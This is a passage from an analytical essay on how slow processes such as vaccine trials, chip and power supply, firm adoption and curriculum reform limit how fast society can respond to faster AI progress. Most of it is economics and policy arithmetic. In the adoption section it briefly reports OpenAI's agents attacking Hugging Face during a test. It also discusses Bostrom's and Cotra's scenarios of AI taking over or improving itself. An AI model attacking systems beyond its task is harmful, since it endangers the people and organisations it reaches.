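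Vaccines take much longer to test and manufacture than to design. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days. Regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. Moderna's volunteers had two doses four weeks apart, and the American regulator wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second. Together these took three months, which no design tool could have shortened. Companies also had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. Factories then had to make the doses, and the world did not reach a billion doses given until April 2021.

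The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the vaccine development time at nine months, more than ten times faster than normal. An international coalition that funds vaccines wants to cut this to 100 days, which would depend on testing vaccines for related viruses in people before an outbreak.

Diagnostic tests follow a similar pattern. German researchers had a laboratory test for COVID-19 by mid-January 2020, but the US government didn't start posting free home tests to households until January 2022. Developers need samples from infected patients to check that a test works, and manufacturers need production lines.

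Work on a specific vaccine or test starts when an outbreak does, so faster AI progress doesn't lengthen the wait between the outbreak and the first doses. But it leaves less time beforehand to run early trials and build factories.

Stockpiles have to be ready in advance. At the start of 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, the masks that filter out most airborne particles, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. By the end of that year 3M, the largest American maker, was producing about 95 million a month in the United States. At that rate, it would have needed about three years to make 3.5 billion.

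Suppose a government buys 50 million respirators a month and the danger arrives in 60 months. The government will have 3 billion by then. If a one-off shift brings the danger forward by three months, it will have 2.85 billion, or 5% fewer. If AI progress instead runs 1.5 times as fast, the danger arrives in month 40 and the government will have 2 billion. Buying runs almost entirely on calendar time, but the harm from losing time is gradual. A stockpile that is two-thirds full still protects many people, whereas a vaccine trial that is two-thirds complete protects hardly anyone.

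Air disinfection is the slowest of these defences. Far-UVC lamps give off a kind of ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs and seems to do little harm to skin and eyes. Evidence on the effects of long-term exposure takes years to collect, however many researchers work on it. Installation would also be slow. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, and fitting 1,000 of them a day would take 16 years. Fitting its roughly 130,000 schools at that rate would take just over four months, so prioritising the most important buildings would shorten the wait considerably.

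IFP thinks attackers have the advantage in parts of biology, because a bad pandemic could spread faster than people can deploy lamps or vaccines. It therefore supports restricting access to some dangerous biological capabilities, as well as building defences.

### Submarines

Military equipment takes longer still. The US Navy began studying a replacement for its nuclear-missile submarines in 2008, ordered the first of the Columbia class in 2020, and expects it to start patrols in the early 2030s. The Navy plans to build twelve, with the last serving into the 2080s.

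Submarines deter attacks because enemies can't find them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, sensors would reach a level otherwise expected in 2130. The last Columbia-class submarine would not yet have made its first deployment, but sensors would already be about fifty years ahead of what its designers had to plan for at the end of its life.

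The tenfold figure is a generous assumption, because new sensors need trials at sea. A rival navy would also need years to build them and place them across an ocean. The Americans could replace a submarine's electronics during a refit, but not its hull. If the acceleration began three months earlier, sensors would gain just over two extra years of progress by 2040, which is small compared with a century. The pace of AI-driven research therefore matters far more here than its starting date.

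Armed forces can also be slow to use what they have. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it.

### Does AI favour the defenders?

Defenders may eventually gain the advantage in software, because owners can search their own code with the same tools as attackers and can change it. Once every owner has patched a flaw, attackers can no longer use it. Anthropic expects software to end up far safer, after a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

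Attacks in 2026 give this view some support. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked described AI as a working part of an attack, and Rapid7's head of intelligence said the feared explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized". This evidence covers only detected attacks, from months when access to the strongest models was still restricted.

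Different researchers using AI often find the same flaws. Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, complained in May that duplicate reports had made its security mailing list almost unmanageable, and VulnCheck counted 1,670 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger. If AI tools keep finding the same flaws, fixing them removes much of what an attacker with a similar tool would find. But until maintainers fix them, that attacker will probably find them too.

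The defenders' advantage depends on getting strong models first, on patches reaching the machines that need them, and on programmers not adding flaws faster than others remove them. The last condition is less certain now that AI writes so much code. Faster AI progress can also make unfixed flaws accumulate. Maintainers who can fix 100 flaws a month just keep up if a new model reveals 1,200 more each year. If such models come every eight months, maintainers face 150 new flaws a month, and the backlog grows by 600 a year unless they get more help.

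IFP expects AI to be able to rewrite the old software that runs critical infrastructure, but predicts that slow government purchasing will delay the work. It says officials could start fixing the purchasing process now. It also warns against doing some jobs too early, such as proving mathematically that all such software is secure. That would be very expensive today, but better models may soon make it affordable.

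## What happens if AI research speeds up but chips and power do not?

If AI research speeds up but chips and power do not, each new capability arrives when there is less computing power to run it than there would have been otherwise. At the growth rates of late 2026, a capability that arrives six months early can use about 60% of the computing power that would have been available on the original date. Fewer copies of the system can run, which slows dangers that depend on large numbers of them. The shortage does little against dangers that need only a few copies, and it also leaves safety researchers with less computing power.

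### How long chips and power take

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, according to the think tank CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). Customers have already booked TSMC's most advanced production lines through 2028, as well as an Arizona factory that TSMC had not started building.

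Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Three companies make almost all of it, and they have to build new factories to make more. The head of SK Hynix, one of the three, has said the shortage could last until 2030.

Chip makers react to AI progress, but late. TSMC and the major memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Earlier booms had left them with too many factories, and they doubted that the demand would last. They are now investing heavily, and TSMC's chief executive expects supply to meet demand in 2027 at the earliest, more than four years after ChatGPT came out. A surprising AI result today could add hardly any factory output before 2029.

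Data centres are quicker to build, and the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days, and describes grid connections as the bottleneck. In 2024 the utility serving northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, warned that big new sites might wait up to seven years to be connected.

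Companies that can't wait generate their own power from natural gas, so there is now a queue for gas turbines as well. Delivery times had reached five years by July 2026, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026) reports that GE Vernova, a large American maker, was scheduling deliveries for 2031. Siemens Energy received more orders in 18 months than in the previous two decades, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026).

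| What a company needs | Time in 2026 | What money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | 2 to 4 years or more | win production slots from other customers |
| High-bandwidth memory | years, with a shortage perhaps until 2030 | outbid other buyers, where contracts leave any to buy |
| Data centre | under 2 years, 4 months at the quickest | build sooner |
| Grid connection | several years in busy areas | pay for power on site instead |
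| Gas turbine | about 5 years | buy an earlier place in the queue, or a stopgap |

One buyer can pay to get power sooner without speeding up the world's total supply. Tom's Hardware reports that a developer paid $25 million to reserve a turbine delivery slot, and that others use old aircraft engines as generators. But the law firm Foley & Lardner, citing the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts turbine orders at 110 gigawatts and manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 gigawatts, so a buyer who pays for an earlier turbine mostly delays someone else's.

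AI companies have also already taken much of the chipmaking capacity they could get by outbidding other industries. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and more than 90% of the packaging that joins memory to processors. They took only about 12% of the most advanced processor output, so they could still take processor capacity from phone makers. By 2026 TSMC was running its busiest advanced lines near or above their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance.

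### The computing power available at arrival

If the world's AI computing power grows by a factor of g each year and a capability arrives D months early, the computing power available when it arrives is g^(−D/12) times what it would have been on the original date.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing power grew 2.6 times in a year as of November 2026, while Epoch AI estimates growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch AI measures computing power by the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. At 2.6 times a year, the total would reach 32 million by the middle of 2026 and 52 million by the end. If a capability expected at the end of the year arrived in the middle instead, 62% as much computing power would be available for it. The few months it takes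 to install new chips would not change this share, because the delay applies on both dates.

| Capability arrives | Share available if computing power grows 2.6× a year | Share available if it grows 3.3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months early | 79% | 74% |
| 6 months early | 62% | 55% |
| 12 months early | 38% | 30% |

Growth in power use gives a similar result. Ostrovsky reports that the power needs of AI data centres roughly double every year. Chips also do about 40% more computation per watt each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Together these allow total computation to grow about 2.8 times a year. Electricity use by data centres of all kinds grows more slowly. It rose 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Goldman Sachs expects American data centres to need 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025.

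If research runs faster throughout, each later milestone arrives with a smaller share of the computing power it would have had on its original date, whereas a one-off shift leaves that share the same for every later milestone. At 1.5 times the pace, a milestone due in month 36 arrives in month 24 with 38% of the computing power, and one due in month 72 arrives in month 48 with 15%.

But companies also need chips to develop a capability in the first place. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, and the efficiency of training methods about threefold. To develop a capability six months early, a company must therefore train with half the computing power, using methods twice as efficient as they would have been on the original date. Methods would normally reach that level seven or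 eight months after the original date, so they must be more than a year ahead of schedule. A research speedup without more chips would probably bring capabilities forward by less than it brings methods forward.

### Fewer copies and a smaller overhang

If each copy of a system needs as much computing power as it would have on the original date, 62% of the chips can run only 62% as many copies. Hardware already limits how much work AI systems do. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for the text they process seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If an AI that could do most office jobs came early, it would replace fewer workers in its first months, and criminals could run fewer copies of it to deceive people.

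The number of copies that can run depends on how much computing power each one needs. If the better methods that brought the capability forward also halve that amount, 62% of the chips can run 24% more copies than the original schedule allowed. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, much faster than raw computing power. If that growth comes entirely from better chips, a capability that arrives six months early will have 47% of the capacity it would have had on the original schedule. If some of the growth comes from better software, that part would arrive early along with the rest of the research.

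A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power larger than current AI methods use. When methods improve, a new system can spread quickly across existing computers, and capability jumps. If the new system arrives earlier, the stock of computing power is smaller, and so is the overhang.

Even so, a large overhang may remain because frontier companies use only part of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of it at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran systems such as advertising and recommendations. A company with a very valuable new system could rent some of those chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. A company that doubled its share of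 the world's computing power would more than make up for a 38% smaller stock.

That room for expansion may not last. If the two leading companies start with a fifth of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total, they will use about 80% of it within five years. The amount of spare hardware left matters for Paul Christiano's view that faster progress now means slower progress later, because companies can't expand later into hardware they are already using.

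### Safety research, defence and chip tracking

Safety researchers also have less computing power when a capability arrives early. If a company always gives them a tenth of its chips and its total grows 2.6 times a year, they have 62% as much when a capability arrives six months early as they would have had on the original date. Their total computing up to that day is also about 62% of what it would have been, because under such fast growth most of it is recent. Safety experiments that need a lot of computing therefore don't keep up fully, even under a one-off shift.

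Outside researchers are worse off because they have to rent chips. Renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, although newer chips are far better. CNAS warns that rising prices could shut academics out. Congress approved $30 million in 2026 for a programme that gives researchers computing power, while large technology companies planned to spend about $690 billion.

Defenders against hacking may lose less from a chip shortage. Attackers would have fewer chips too, and software maintainers already have thousands of unfixed flaws and too few people to fix them, so the shortage would slow the search for new flaws more than the repairs. The shortage matters more for a company that relies on AI to watch its network continuously, and Genewein and colleagues expect both attackers and defenders to use much more AI as it gets cheaper.

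Devices for tracking chips are another gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS wants chips to be able to verify their location, but treaty inspectors could not learn from location alone what the chips were computing.

Suppose every chip sold from some date carries a tracking device, and old chips stay in use. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.6 times a year, 85% of it would be trackable after two years. If a dangerous capability expected at that point came six months early, only 76% would be trackable when it arrived. A software update for existing chips would cover them sooner, but owners could probably disable it more easily. If the devices were due to go on sale just before the capability was originally expected, they would come too late to help.

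### Bostrom's case against faster hardware

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers the opposite case, in which hardware improves faster. He concluded that this was probably undesirable, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book. Machine intelligence would arrive sooner, and its builders could rely more on brute force and would need to understand less about what they were making. A larger hardware overhang could make the jump to superintelligence faster, leaving less time to respond and less chance of limiting the hardware an AI could reach. Cheap hardware would also help small projects compete, and he expected them to care less about safety. One possible benefit was that a fast jump makes a single decision-maker more likely to end up in control, which would avoid a dangerous competition.

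All of these arguments against faster hardware, except the one about early arrival, support a hardware lag. The argument about understanding is the weakest today, because a company can make its training methods twice as efficient without learning more about how the resulting model works.

The notes include objections from Kenzi Amodei, who thought Bostrom's conclusion was probably right but questioned some of his reasons. One concerns state risk, the danger that builds up while the world stays in some condition, such as having nuclear weapons. Bostrom thought the state risks of waiting for AI were small compared with the step risk of AI itself. Amodei pointed out that astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of another civilisation. Something must make it very rare for a star to produce a civilisation that spreads through space. If that obstacle lies ahead of us, it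 probably isn't an AI that takes over and spreads, because astronomers would have noticed one of those too. On this argument, other dangers deserve more weight, which strengthens the case for shortening the period before AI.

A commenter replied that an AI could destroy its makers without colonising the universe. The obstacle may also lie in the past, for instance in the origin of life. The argument is too uncertain to justify hurrying.

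Amodei also doubted Bostrom's claim that hardware was already good enough for most of the uses that help people communicate and deliberate. She argued that people in the 1960s could have thought the same and been wrong. Later developments support her, since the language models that safety researchers now study were built using chips made after the notes appeared in 2015.

Another dispute is about whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, which considers only people who exist now or will exist anyway, speed looks attractive because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die. But according to the notes, once people have a fair chance of much longer lives, they also have more to lose in a catastrophe and should be more careful.

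According to the notes, an assessment built from many detailed arguments may be brittle. For example, in the calculation above, halving the compute needed to run each copy turns a 38% fall in the number of copies into a 24% rise.

### When a hardware lag reduces danger

The effect depends mostly on how much hardware a capability needs before it becomes dangerous. Suppose a capability is due in month 24 but becomes dangerous only in month 30, when there are enough chips to run it on a huge scale. A regulator who needs ten months to write rules after seeing the capability finishes in month 34, four months too late. If faster research brings the capability forward to month 18, the rules are ready in month 28, two months before there are enough chips. Here the research speedup makes people safer, because the regulator can start earlier and the danger still begins in month 30.

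A danger that needs only a few copies of an AI still comes six months earlier. One person asking an AI for help with a biological weapon needs hardly any hardware, and society has six months less to build the vaccine factories and respirator stockpiles that would protect people.

The hardest case is AI that improves itself. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra contrasts two views of what happens once AI can automate AI research. In the first, better software alone produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology barely changes. In the second, the process speeds up fully only when AI also automates the physical work, including making chips, which takes years. If the second view is right, a chip shortage slows the most dangerous stage and gives people time to respond. If the first is right, the shortage mostly limits how many copies of the AI can run, and it leaves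 defenders short of chips during those months.

A lag in chip supply can also end badly. The factories that companies are paying for now will deliver most of their chips around the end of the decade. If AI methods have improved a lot by then, each new batch of chips can immediately run systems much more capable than today's, and the number of these systems could rise faster than expected by institutions that are used to scarcity.

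## How fast do firms, workers and schools adapt?

Many firms try a new AI tool within months but take years to reorganise their work around it. A school system can take four years to change what it teaches. Some researchers see this slowness as protection, because much of AI's effect comes only once people put it to work. Others point to dangers that can arrive before any firm adopts AI.

### From the first motor to the electric factory

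In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David tried to explain why computers had brought such small gains in measured productivity by comparing them with electric motors. American factories began driving machinery with electric motors in about 1883, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In 1899 motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. Their share passed 50% around 1919 and reached 78% in 1929.

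A steam-powered factory usually had one engine, which turned iron shafts running the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows beside them. The first owners to buy large electric motors put one where the engine had been and kept the shafts. Later they gave each group of machines a motor, and finally each machine its own. They could then arrange machines in the order materials moved and use lighter, single-storey buildings. Output per hour worked in manufacturing grew 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards.

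David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that factories were slow to electrify largely because the old ones still worked and replacing them was unprofitable. Between 1914 and the 1920s, electricity also became much cheaper, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70% faster than prices, mainly because the war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. If inventors had produced the motor five years earlier, the war and the immigration laws would still have come when they did, so factories would probably have electrified less than five years sooner.

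A firm that adopts AI has fewer buildings to replace, but it has to connect the AI to its records, train its staff and decide who checks the results. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) says that better AI makes productivity gains possible but does not guarantee them, and warns that AI's abilities can grow faster than organisations can absorb them. Liability also slows adoption. A hospital wants to know who pays if an AI system misses a diagnosis, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies.

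### How many firms use AI

The share of US businesses that use AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The figures come from a Census Bureau survey sent every two weeks to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each firm answers at most once every twelve weeks (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). If the share keeps rising at the same rate, half of US businesses will use AI by late 2029, seven years after ChatGPT came out. Electric motors took about 36 years to go from their first use in a factory to supplying half of factory power.

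But the survey counts any use of AI, however narrow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 57% of the firms using AI last winter used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The survey also counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Weighted by number of employees, the share of firms using AI last winter rises from 18% to 32%.

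Firms predict their own AI adoption fairly well. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the actual share at the end of June was in line with that (Federal Reserve, 2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23% expected to be using it six months later (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), and the figure for early October was slightly higher. So most adoption seems to follow plans firms already have, and a surprising new model probably has only a small effect on it within six months.

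Other surveys find far more use. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its own training programme for small businesses, according to the Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. They came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

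| Survey | Share of firms using AI | Sign of deeper change |
|---|---|---|
| Census survey, autumn 2026 | 24.6% | 57% of users in three or fewer functions (previous winter) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | nine in ten executives report no effect on jobs or productivity in three years |
| Goldman Sachs, in The Tribune | 86% | 15% have fully integrated AI into their core operations |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | nearly 90% | 37% report some effect on operating profit |

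The Census survey is the only one of the four designed to represent all American businesses. The others cover larger or more ambitious firms, but in all four, AI use is much more common than reorganisation.

### Agents and profits

In the McKinsey survey, the share of large organisations that had moved beyond trials of AI agents and were scaling them rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. The share of smaller organisations doing so stayed at 22%, and the share of all respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. If AI time horizons double every four months, they doubled between two and three times in the ten to eleven months between the two surveys.

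Individuals gained more than their employers did. Of respondents who use AI in their own work, 80% said it had made them more productive. Cost explains part of the gap, since one in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

The 6% of respondents whose organisations gained most from AI resemble the factory owners who rebuilt their plants. Nearly three-quarters of these respondents said they had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the rest. But this group had only 92 members, who judged their own success, and a firm may redesign its work because it is already benefiting from AI. The comparison therefore can't show how much the redesign contributed.

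Respondents have also expected job losses too soon. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Now 39% expect cuts within a year. If they are overestimating by the same proportion as last year, about 17% will report cuts in 2027.

### Are young workers already losing out?

In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of payroll records covering millions of American workers. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Employment of older workers in the same highly exposed occupations had held steady or grown.

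Critics dispute that AI caused this. Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a 2022 tax change made software development more expensive for American firms. Comparing workers within the same firm controls for shocks that affect all of them equally, but not for shocks that make firms cut junior programmers first. The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause, because in late 2023, a year after the decline began, only 3 to 5% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

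The Stanford economists found the same pattern when they left out technology firms and computing jobs, which weakens explanations based on the technology industry. Workers may also use AI before their employers report it. Allen (2026) notes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, while about 18% of firms reported using AI at the end of the year. Still, informal use can hardly explain a decline that began weeks after ChatGPT's release. AI probably accounts for some of the later decline, but the study can't show how much.

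If AI is a large part of why firms are hiring fewer young workers, those workers feel its effects years before firms reorganise, because a firm can stop hiring without redesigning anything. Students have little chance to react, because someone who chose a four-year computing degree in autumn 2021, before ChatGPT was released, graduated in 2025.

### England's curriculum and the school year

Schools can change a rule quickly, but they take much longer to change what they teach. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, weeks after its release, and lifted the block that May.

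In July 2024 the newly elected British government commissioned a review of England's national curriculum. The reviewers reported in November 2025. The government plans to publish the new curriculum in spring 2027, and schools will start teaching it in September 2028, 50 months after the review began. At the faster rate, AI time horizons would double about twelve times in that period. Pupils who start secondary school at 11 that September will finish the curriculum in 2033, at 16.

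England has done this faster before. It announced in January 2012 that it would replace its information technology lessons, and began teaching computing in September 2014. But teachers took longer to catch up. In 2017 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reported that most computing teachers were teaching an unfamiliar subject without adequate support.

An election set off the current curriculum review, so it would not have started earlier if AI had arrived three months earlier. Even if AI had set off a review, the new lessons would have to wait for the start of a school year, so a three-month shift would bring them forward by a whole year or not at all.

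### Three lags in the public response

Governments have to notice changes in the workplace before they can help. Liu, writing about AI-controlled robots, names the three parts of the delay described earlier.

The observational lag is the time it takes officials to see what is happening. Employment statistics show whether a person has a job, but not which tasks the job includes. If robots take over moving goods around a warehouse, the staff may go on picking and packing under the same job titles while their hours and pay fall. Robot statistics don't help much either, because they give the number of robots (177 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide in 2024) but not what the robots do.

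Even a good survey can give a misleading picture of AI adoption. In September 2025 an investment firm's chart of Census data appeared to show AI use falling at large companies. Two months later the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

The institutional lag is the time between a confirmed signal and a substantive response. Liu argues that employment agencies deal with jobs and firms, while AI often changes tasks within a job, and that retraining takes longer than changing a workflow. The distributive lag is the time until support reaches the people who need it. Unemployment benefits usually start after a formal job loss, so a worker whose hours shrink may get nothing, while the owners of the technology gain early. The lags often follow one another,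 but people can lose income even when officials see exactly what is happening.

A faster pace would lengthen the queue for support. In an invented example, AI puts 600,000 people out of work over five years, and colleges can retrain 10,000 a month, which is just enough. If the job losses come 1.5 times as fast, 15,000 people need retraining each month for 40 months, and 200,000 are still waiting when the job losses stop. The last of them wait 20 months. A one-off shift creates no such queue if the courses start when the job losses do.

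### Slow adoption as a brake

That example assumes that job losses keep pace with AI research, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes advances in AI methods from the products that companies build with them and from people's use of those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster progress in laboratories doesn't produce equally fast change in products or their use. In slides published in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

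The limits are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospital tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which often fail in real use, and to self-driving cars, which took far longer than expected because traffic produces so many unusual situations. They don't claim that adapting is easy. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says the word "normal" may have misled readers, and recommends resilience, the capacity to cope with harms as they appear.

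The surveys support much of this. In McKinsey's surveys, many more large organisations were scaling agents in 2026 than in 2025, but the share of respondents who reported any effect on profit didn't grow. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also accepts that adoption is slow in fields where safety matters, but argues that they use good points like this one to play down AI's impact.

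But adoption could speed up. New firms have no old way of working to replace, and Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that once AI is better than every human expert, people could copy it into billions of artificial workers, which would overwhelm institutions before superintelligence arrived. Firms would need much less training and reorganisation to use such workers than to use today's tools. The essay says capital would be the limit, and chips are currently the scarcest part of that capital.

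### Dangers that don't wait for adoption

A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need the hospital to have adopted AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. AI research doesn't need to wait for other industries either. A few companies build the models, write their own software and can measure many of the results quickly, so they can adopt a new model long before a bank or a school does.

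Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the best defences against misuse lie outside the AI model. Email filters, for example, can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. But people have to adopt these defences too, and slow adoption helps attackers.

How much harm a speedup does depends on which kind of danger people face. Suppose all AI progress comes six months earlier, but firms adopt AI only one and a half months earlier, a responsiveness of 0.25. The 0.25 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the responsiveness.

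| Kind of danger | Danger arrives earlier by | Preparation lost if a law has a fixed date | Preparation lost if firms must adopt a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes from firms using AI, such as a faulty medical system | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | none |
| Needs no adoption, such as AI-assisted hacking | 6 months | 6 months | 4.5 months |

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most danger from AI comes through its use, a uniform speedup does little harm, because slow adoption delays the danger as well as the response. But if the worst dangers don't depend on wide adoption, slow adoption makes the same speedup more harmful, because laboratories and criminals advance by six months in the time the firms they threaten advance by six weeks.

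A faster pace also makes slow adoption a weaker brake, in a way that a one-off shift does not. Suppose a firm takes two years to reorganise around AI. With a doubling every four months, AI goes through six doublings in that time, or nine at 1.5 times the pace. If the firm then installs the newest model, it gets a larger jump in ability at once, and its managers and regulators have no experience of the models in between. Slow adoption delays some accidents, including the small ones that people learn from.

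## Can AI tools speed up the slow processes?

AI tools can shorten some slow processes by months, mainly by reading, sorting and drafting documents faster than officials can. They help much less with steps that exist to give people time to react, or that are valid only if people do them, such as voting. Those steps set a minimum length for the whole process, however good the tools become.

### Amdahl's law

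In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that the processors can share. The same arithmetic applies to a process in a ministry. If a fraction s of the process can't be shortened, and tools do the rest n times faster, the process takes s + (1 − s)/n of its original time.

If tools cannot speed up 30% of a 24-month process (s = 0.3), doing the other 70% ten times as fast cuts the process to 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of its length, or about 9 months. Doing that 70% instantly would still leave 7.2 months.

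| Share that nothing can shorten | Rest done twice as fast | Rest done ten times as fast | Rest done instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.2 months | 4.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 30% | 15.6 months | 8.9 months | 7.2 months |
| 50% | 18.0 months | 13.2 months | 12.0 months |
| 70% | 20.4 months | 17.5 months | 16.8 months |

In the 30% row, replacing tools that speed up work tenfold with tools that do it instantly saves less than two months. Keeping the tenfold tools but cutting the fixed share from 30% to 10% saves more than four months. A legislature that shortens a waiting period may therefore save more time than a ministry that buys a better model.

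The law also limits how large a speedup in AI progress the tools can offset. If a process shrinks from 24 months to 8.9 and AI advances 2.7 times as fast, the same amount of AI progress happens during the process as before. With s = 0.3, even perfect tools can't offset a speedup of more than 1/s, or about 3.3 times.

Faster tools can change an office job, though Amdahl assumed that the job stays the same. The tools can create more work to check, and people under pressure may skip a slow step instead of waiting for it, both of which have happened in software development.

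### What happened to software developers

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it goes in. By April 2026 the average active developer wrote 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025. After allowing for everything that affected all developers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate the gain from AI at about 46%, but they warn that its size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

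The company's number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to approval, but the company mostly handled the increase by relying less on human review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment.

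Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the share of undone changes would miss flaws that take longer to appear. Something similar may be happening in open-source software. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests that AI agents wrote in popular projects, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment.

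Across a much larger group, most of the gain disappeared before the software reached users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Those who adopted every generation of AI tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, developers launched more new apps, but people's total use of new apps didn't grow.

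Demirer and colleagues attribute this to code being a poor substitute for human effort at later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If, for illustration, code and human effort have equal weight at some stage, doubling the code while holding human effort fixed raises that stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by 26%.

By a crude application of Amdahl's law, writing code 17 times as fast but releasing only 1.3 times as much software would imply that about three-quarters of the work couldn't be shortened. Lines of code are a poor measure of speed, so the true share could be quite different. Governments should probably expect smaller gains, because software is the field where these tools are most advanced, and He and colleagues consider their company an unusually favourable case.

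### Sorting what the public says

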